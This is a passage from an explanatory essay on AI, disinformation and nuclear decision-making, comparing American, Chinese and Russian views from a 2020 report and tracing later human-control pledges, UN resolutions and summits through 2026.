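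Propaganda can also deceive the government that produces it. Lewis examines this "blowback" in *Bum Dope, Blowback, and the Bomb*. One of his cases is a Russian campaign claiming that the United States could convert its missile defences in Poland and Romania to launch nuclear weapons at Russia's leaders. Jablanski and colleagues write that Russian arms control negotiators came to believe the story. If they did, the campaign affected policy, but only over years. Loehrke describes Lewis's argument as inconclusive, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a negotiator believes a claim or finds it useful.

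### Correcting errors in public

The same technology helps people expose falsehoods. At the roundtable, one participant described using live social media reports to estimate the range of a North Korean missile before it landed. Bellingcat, a network of investigators who work from public material, challenged false accounts of the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine. Governments have better intelligence than these groups, but the groups make it harder for governments to keep secrets. A government that cannot hide its preparations for war may be more cautious.

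O'Loughlin points out that such checks are often slow and may get little publicity. Accurate information can also cause trouble. In the imagined Cuban crisis, a correct report from amateur analysts deprives Kennedy of his six days of private deliberation.

### What the editors recommend

Trinkunas and colleagues make four proposals, most designed for the United States. They want social media companies to change business models that reward attention regardless of accuracy. American law makes it difficult to regulate speech, so they suggest starting with rules on transparency and the sources of posts. They admit that nobody has yet found a profitable alternative to the current business models.

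The editors' second proposal is to give leaders more time. Russian missiles would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and a president might feel compelled to launch the country's land-based missiles before they were destroyed. The editors suggest dropping the requirement to be able to launch on warning, making the missiles mobile, or scrapping those in silos. The US government has instead chosen to build a new silo-based missile, Sentinel. More time would also help mainly in the last minutes of a crisis, and the roundtable's organisers thought false information would have had most of its effect by then.

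Thirdly, the editors want more than one person to approve the use of nuclear weapons. They cite a proposal requiring both the defence secretary and the attorney general to agree before a president could start a nuclear attack. Suppose that a president and one other official each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving an attack. If they judge independently, the chance that both do is 1 per cent. If the official defers to the president half the time and judges independently otherwise, it is 5.5 per cent. Some deference is likely, because presidents choose their own cabinets. A president would also have to accept a limit on presidential power, or Congress would have to impose one.

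The most practical idea is to give senior leaders a small team, trained to recognise manipulation, that would check information reaching them from outside official channels. This needs no treaty or new weapons, and the editors think protecting leaders may be easier than protecting the public. But the team can only help if leaders listen to it, and a leader who distrusts intelligence briefings may well distrust the team too.

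### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The 2019 India-Pakistan crisis over Kashmir was an earlier test of these ideas. Freedman and Williams include it in their study of state information campaigns and whether social media have really changed strategic affairs. The fighting in 2025 was more serious, and by then AI-made fakes had become easy to produce.

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck targets in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, and the two countries attacked each other with missiles, drones and artillery until a ceasefire on 10 May.

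The best-known AI fake was a video, made by altering footage of an older press conference, in which Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, appeared to admit the loss of two fighter jets. It drew about 700,000 views on X, and several Indian news outlets reported it as real before Bellingcat and others exposed it. Much of the other false material did not involve AI. People passed off old war footage and video game clips as new fighting, and an official Pakistani government account shared one of the game clips. Indian television channels reported that India's navy had attacked the port of Karachi. The port's X account appeared to confirm heavy damage, but the port authority later said that hackers had taken over the account.

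Officials also relied on online material. When CNN asked Asif, who was defence minister again, for evidence that Pakistan had shot down Indian jets, he said it was all over social media. Pakistan did shoot down Indian aircraft, so he was not necessarily wrong, but social media was a poor source for a minister to cite. Days after the ceasefire, the foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, praised Pakistan's air force in the Senate by quoting a British newspaper's front page that turned out to be fake.

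The rumour with the most obvious nuclear danger was that India had hit a nuclear site in Pakistan's Kirana Hills and caused a radiation leak. India's air force denied striking the site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said there had been no leak from any Pakistani nuclear facility. Pakistan's leaders, whose reaction mattered most, could check the rumour for themselves, but they would have found it much harder to check a false report that India was preparing a nuclear launch.

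No public evidence links any of these falsehoods to a decision to attack, escalate or stop. India said its first strikes were a response to the Pahalgam attack, and it launched them before most of the false material about the fighting appeared. The ceasefire followed American diplomacy and a call between senior officers on a military hotline, although India and Pakistan disagree about how much the Americans contributed. Records of the leaders' private discussions remain secret, so the falsehoods may still have had a smaller influence. The clearest official response to online information was censorship. X said that India had ordered it to block more than 8,000 accounts, including some belonging to international news organisations.

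## Where did the American, Chinese and Russian authors differ, and what became of their proposals?

The three national papers in the 2020 report describe similar technology, but disagree about what drives the competition over it and what could restrain it. The authors expressed their own views, not those of their governments. Since then, several nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, but none of these promises includes a way to check it.

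| | Scharre | Chinese association | Kozyulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is military AI? | A general-purpose technology, like electricity | A way to improve weapons and to support or make decisions | An improvement to known weapons, not a new type |
| Is there an arms race? | No, but competition could make AI less safe | An "algorithm race" is likely | Yes, and Russia could fall behind |
| What drives it? | Commercial innovation and fear of being slower than a rival | The battlefield advantage of better and faster AI | American military technology, especially missile defence |
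| Can agreements work? | For some uses, but not for AI as a whole | Probably not for algorithms | For transparency, though nobody can stop development |

### An arms race or a safety problem?

Scharre reserves the term "arms race" for cases like battleships and nuclear weapons, where countries spent more and more without gaining a clear advantage. He argues that countries were not competing over AI in that way in 2019, but that the pressure to keep up could still lead them to skimp on testing.

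The Chinese association takes the phrase "algorithm race" from Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. It compares this race to the US-Soviet arms race, but thinks relations between the major powers are too poor for an arms control agreement like the ones those two countries reached. Speed is a large part of AI's appeal, and the association cites a simulated air battle in 2016 in which software flying an F-15 defeated a human-piloted F-22, supposedly because it could react 250 times faster.

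The association also expects AI to predict the outcomes of wars more accurately. Spindel infers that countries might then fight only when they had a strong chance of winning, but objects that uncertainty is useful with nuclear weapons, because a leader who is unsure whether a first strike would succeed has a good reason not to try one. And if each side's software predicted its own victory, both might be more willing to fight.

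Kozyulin writes that Russia responded to American missile defence by speeding up work on hypersonic missiles, and he expects military AI to provoke similar reactions. A country that cannot match a rival's technology may turn to an "asymmetric response", a different and often more dangerous kind of weapon. His examples are the Poseidon torpedo and Skiff, a nuclear-armed missile based on the ocean floor.

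To show how far behind Russia is, Kozyulin compares its reported military research spending of about $11 million in 2016 with $69 billion for the United States in 2019. The real gap is probably much smaller because, as he acknowledges, Russia keeps many defence costs secret. But his argument depends only on a government believing that it is falling behind.

The further testing Scharre proposed would make American missile defences less likely to fail or hit the wrong target. It would not solve Kozyulin's problem, because a reliable system threatens Russia's deterrent more than an unreliable one.

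### Did the authors agree about nuclear weapons?

According to Spindel's introduction, the authors agree that letting AI make launch decisions is probably unwise and that AI shows promise for nuclear early warning. Their papers only partly support her summary.

The Chinese association writes that soldiers remain the ultimate decision makers and that people must be able to take over from a machine at any time, but it is discussing military AI in general. It doesn't discuss who, or what, should decide on a nuclear launch.

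Scharre comes close to the first point when he warns that delegating authority to machines could have grave consequences when nuclear weapons are involved. He is much more doubtful about early warning than Spindel suggests. She reports his hope for accurate warnings but leaves out his objection about the lack of data on surprise attacks.

Kozyulin warns that using AI to assess and respond to threats would raise the risk of unintended war. He also quotes Vasily Burenok, the president of Russia's missile and artillery academy, who would limit AI to preparing information for a commander. Kozyulin never endorses AI for nuclear early warning. Spindel says he warned that such use could fuel an arms race, but that warning seems to come from a passage about cheap drones that escort combat aircraft and the defences against them.

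Elsewhere he reports Russian research in which air and missile defences became twice as efficient when they worked with "early warning systems". The article he cites is about electronic warfare battalions, so the phrase is probably a mistranslation of the abbreviation "EW".

All three papers favour some form of human control over military AI, and Scharre and Kozyulin are wary of giving machines authority over nuclear weapons. Anyone who cites the 2020 report as evidence that American, Chinese and Russian experts agree on AI in early warning is relying on Spindel's summary rather than the papers themselves.

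### What they proposed

Scharre considers better testing and human command the most powerful tools, partly because a country can adopt them without trusting anyone else. Militaries would test systems in simulations and exercises to find faults, and combine machines' speed with human judgement while keeping people in overall control.

Scharre also reviews how treaties have restricted other technologies. Some limit access to the technology, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does. Others ban a weapon or some uses of it, or limit how many each country may have. Restricting access would not work for AI because researchers publish their methods and anyone can download many trained models. He thinks limits on particular uses are possible, but notes that treaties on the new weapons of the industrial age had mixed success.

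The Chinese association discusses ethics and law. By 2019 there were more than 40 sets of ethical guidelines for AI. The association quotes Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who found that none covered more than 65 per cent of the others. He thought a single code was unnecessary and would be hard to implement, and that countries should coordinate their standards instead.

The association asks states to define autonomous weapons and settle practical legal questions, including whether a commander should have to activate a machine because it can respond faster than a person, and how anyone can tell if an attack is imminent. The second question matters greatly in a nuclear crisis, though the association does not make that connection. Although it is pessimistic about controlling algorithms, it still recommends confidence-building measures and self-restraint.

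Kozyulin offers the most detailed plan for cooperation. He would extend the Vienna Document, an agreement among members of the OSCE, a security organisation that includes Russia, the United States and most of Europe. Under the 2011 version, members exchange data on their forces every year, give at least 42 days' notice of exercises involving 9,000 troops or more, and show one another new types of major weapons.

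Kozyulin wants states to publish similar data on uncrewed weapons on land, in the air, at sea and under water, including plans to deploy them. They would also share data on demonstrations of new autonomous weapons and give notice of certain activities. For example, if a navy planned to test a large fleet of underwater drones near another country's submarine base, advance notice would make that country less likely to mistake the test for the start of an attack on its submarines.

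Such notice helps only if governments are willing to give it. In February 2022, Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain the troops gathering near the Ukrainian border. Russia did not answer and invaded within two weeks.

Participants in the 2019 workshop made more modest proposals. They wanted industry, governments and diplomats to use the same terms, and companies to agree on good programming practice and test protocols. They also suggested including the private sector in the committees that review new weapons, training engineers in international politics, and teaching officials how AI works. They generally agreed that the UN was a useful place to continue the discussion.

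### Why software is harder to verify than missiles

Scharre points out that other states cannot observe software as they can observe ships or missiles. Missiles are large, and a country needs factories, bases and time to build them. Satellites can photograph their silos, and inspectors can count the missiles. New START, the treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year.

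Suppose a treaty bans drones that can fire without human approval, and a country secretly has five among its 100 drones. Inspectors who pick ten drones at random, and can recognise a banned one, have about a 42 per cent chance of finding at least one. But if the banned drones differ only in their software, the country can install the permitted version before the inspectors arrive, which reduces that chance to zero, and reinstall the banned version after they leave.

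Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the permitted software, which would reveal later changes to that copy. The fingerprint would not show what other machines were running, or whether the software would behave safely in a war. States would also hesitate to let rivals examine the code, because the rivals might learn how to deceive it. Scharre thinks other means of verification may be possible but does not describe any.

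Kozyulin's proposed data exchange would partly avoid the problem because it would cover vehicles, which are easier to count, but it would reveal little about what their software could do.

### Promises of human control

In a July 2022 paper for that year's NPT Review Conference, Britain, France and the United States promised to maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on AI in NC3, notes the US-China statement and the British and French policy but mentions no equivalent promise from Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

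The 2024 statement is the clearest advance on what the Chinese association expected in 2019, because Washington and Beijing agreed on something about military AI despite poor relations. It is much easier to accept than a limit on algorithms, since neither government has to give up any weapon or software.

If an AI system reported an attack, recommended a response and drafted the order, and a president approved it two minutes later, this would be consistent with the US-China statement because a person made the decision. The 2022 promise also covers actions that inform the decision, so people should be involved in assessing the warning as well. Neither promise guarantees that those people would have the time or the independent information to notice a mistake.

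Other governments also cannot easily check such a promise, since nuclear command systems are among a state's best-kept secrets. States could explain their procedures, such as how many people must confirm a warning and what evidence they see. Rivals could then ask more specific questions, though the explanations would not reveal cheating.

### The votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly voted on three resolutions about AI and autonomous weapons. The results are in the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

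| Subject | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command, control and communications | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| AI in the military domain | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 |

In its new nuclear resolution, the UN General Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear powers to publish policies stating that such systems will not independently start a decision to use nuclear weapons. It also asks them to voluntarily tell other states how they carry out these policies. Resolutions of this kind do not legally bind states.

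The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea all voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) write in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that all nuclear weapons states either opposed it or abstained. China was not among the opponents, so it must have abstained.

Britain and France had already promised human control, so they probably did not object to the principle. They may have objected because the resolution goes further than their promise. It covers whole command systems, not only the actions critical to a decision, and asks governments to publish how they apply the rule.

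The United States supported a resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed its successor in 2025. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the US delegation said the new text could lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. Klare connects both American votes to President Trump's aim of global dominance in AI. Scharre's interest in limiting particular uses would be a poor guide to American policy in 2025.

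The broader resolution led to a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026, which UNODA organised. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the United States did not attend. Most of the discussion was about conventional war, including American forces' use of the Maven Smart System to help identify targets in Iran earlier that year. Some participants warned about nuclear command systems, and many insisted that humans must make nuclear decisions.

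Participants in Geneva considered information exchanges, a voluntary pledge and a binding ban on AI in targeting. They reached no consensus, though most agreed that they should keep talking. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. Its diplomats have long argued that existing international law is sufficient, which some participants in the 2019 workshop had doubted.

### Summits and treaty conferences

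A separate series of summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague in February 2023. At the first one, the United States launched a political declaration that resembles Scharre's approach. Under the declaration, states should test military AI throughout its life and train the people who use it. The first version also contained the promise of human control over nuclear decisions, but the version that other states endorsed that November did not.

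About 60 countries endorsed a document at the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

Talks on autonomous weapons have moved slowly too. According to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), states agreed in November 2026 to develop regulations by 2028, and Russian opposition weakened the outcome. The talks cover weapons that select and attack targets, so they would not settle how AI may advise a leader on nuclear use.

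The nuclear resolution asks states to raise the issue of human control at meetings of the parties to relevant treaties. The NPT Review Conference in spring 2026 was the most obvious place to do so, since the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all belong to the treaty. AI received enough attention during the preparations and the conference that Arms Control Today assessed it in *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (October 2026). But the conference normally adopts its final document by consensus, so one government can block it. The 2015 and 2022 conferences both ended without a final document. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

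States that reject nuclear weapons can agree more easily. At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries in the nuclear ban treaty called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

### Did the 2020 report influence any of this?

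Many of the later measures resemble ideas in the 2020 report, but this is weak evidence that the report influenced them, because testing, transparency and human control were already common recommendations by 2019. Britain and France describe their commitment to human control as long-standing policy, which suggests that they did not get it from the workshop.

The nuclear resolution does not mention the workshop or the report, and its only footnote refers to an earlier UN resolution. General Assembly resolutions seldom cite research papers, so the omission doesn't rule out influence. The UN names Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico as the draft's original sponsors. Switzerland, which paid for the workshop, was not one of them.

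There is clearer evidence that other organisations read the report. *How should militaries use AI?*, an article by the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, mentions the workshop and quotes the foreword. UNODA still lists the report among its publications. But Klare called the Geneva meeting of June 2026 the first of its kind under UN auspices. UNODA had helped convene the Stanley Center's workshop at UN headquarters seven years earlier, although that was a smaller meeting of invited experts without a General Assembly mandate.

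The Center's work could also have influenced policy through people such as Michael Horowitz. Participants in its January 2018 workshop discussed his draft paper, and in 2022 he joined the Pentagon, where he worked on its policy for military AI, including the American political declaration. But he had written about these subjects for years and would have known the arguments without the workshop. An official's recollection of using the 2020 report, or a draft policy that changed after the meeting, would be better evidence of influence.
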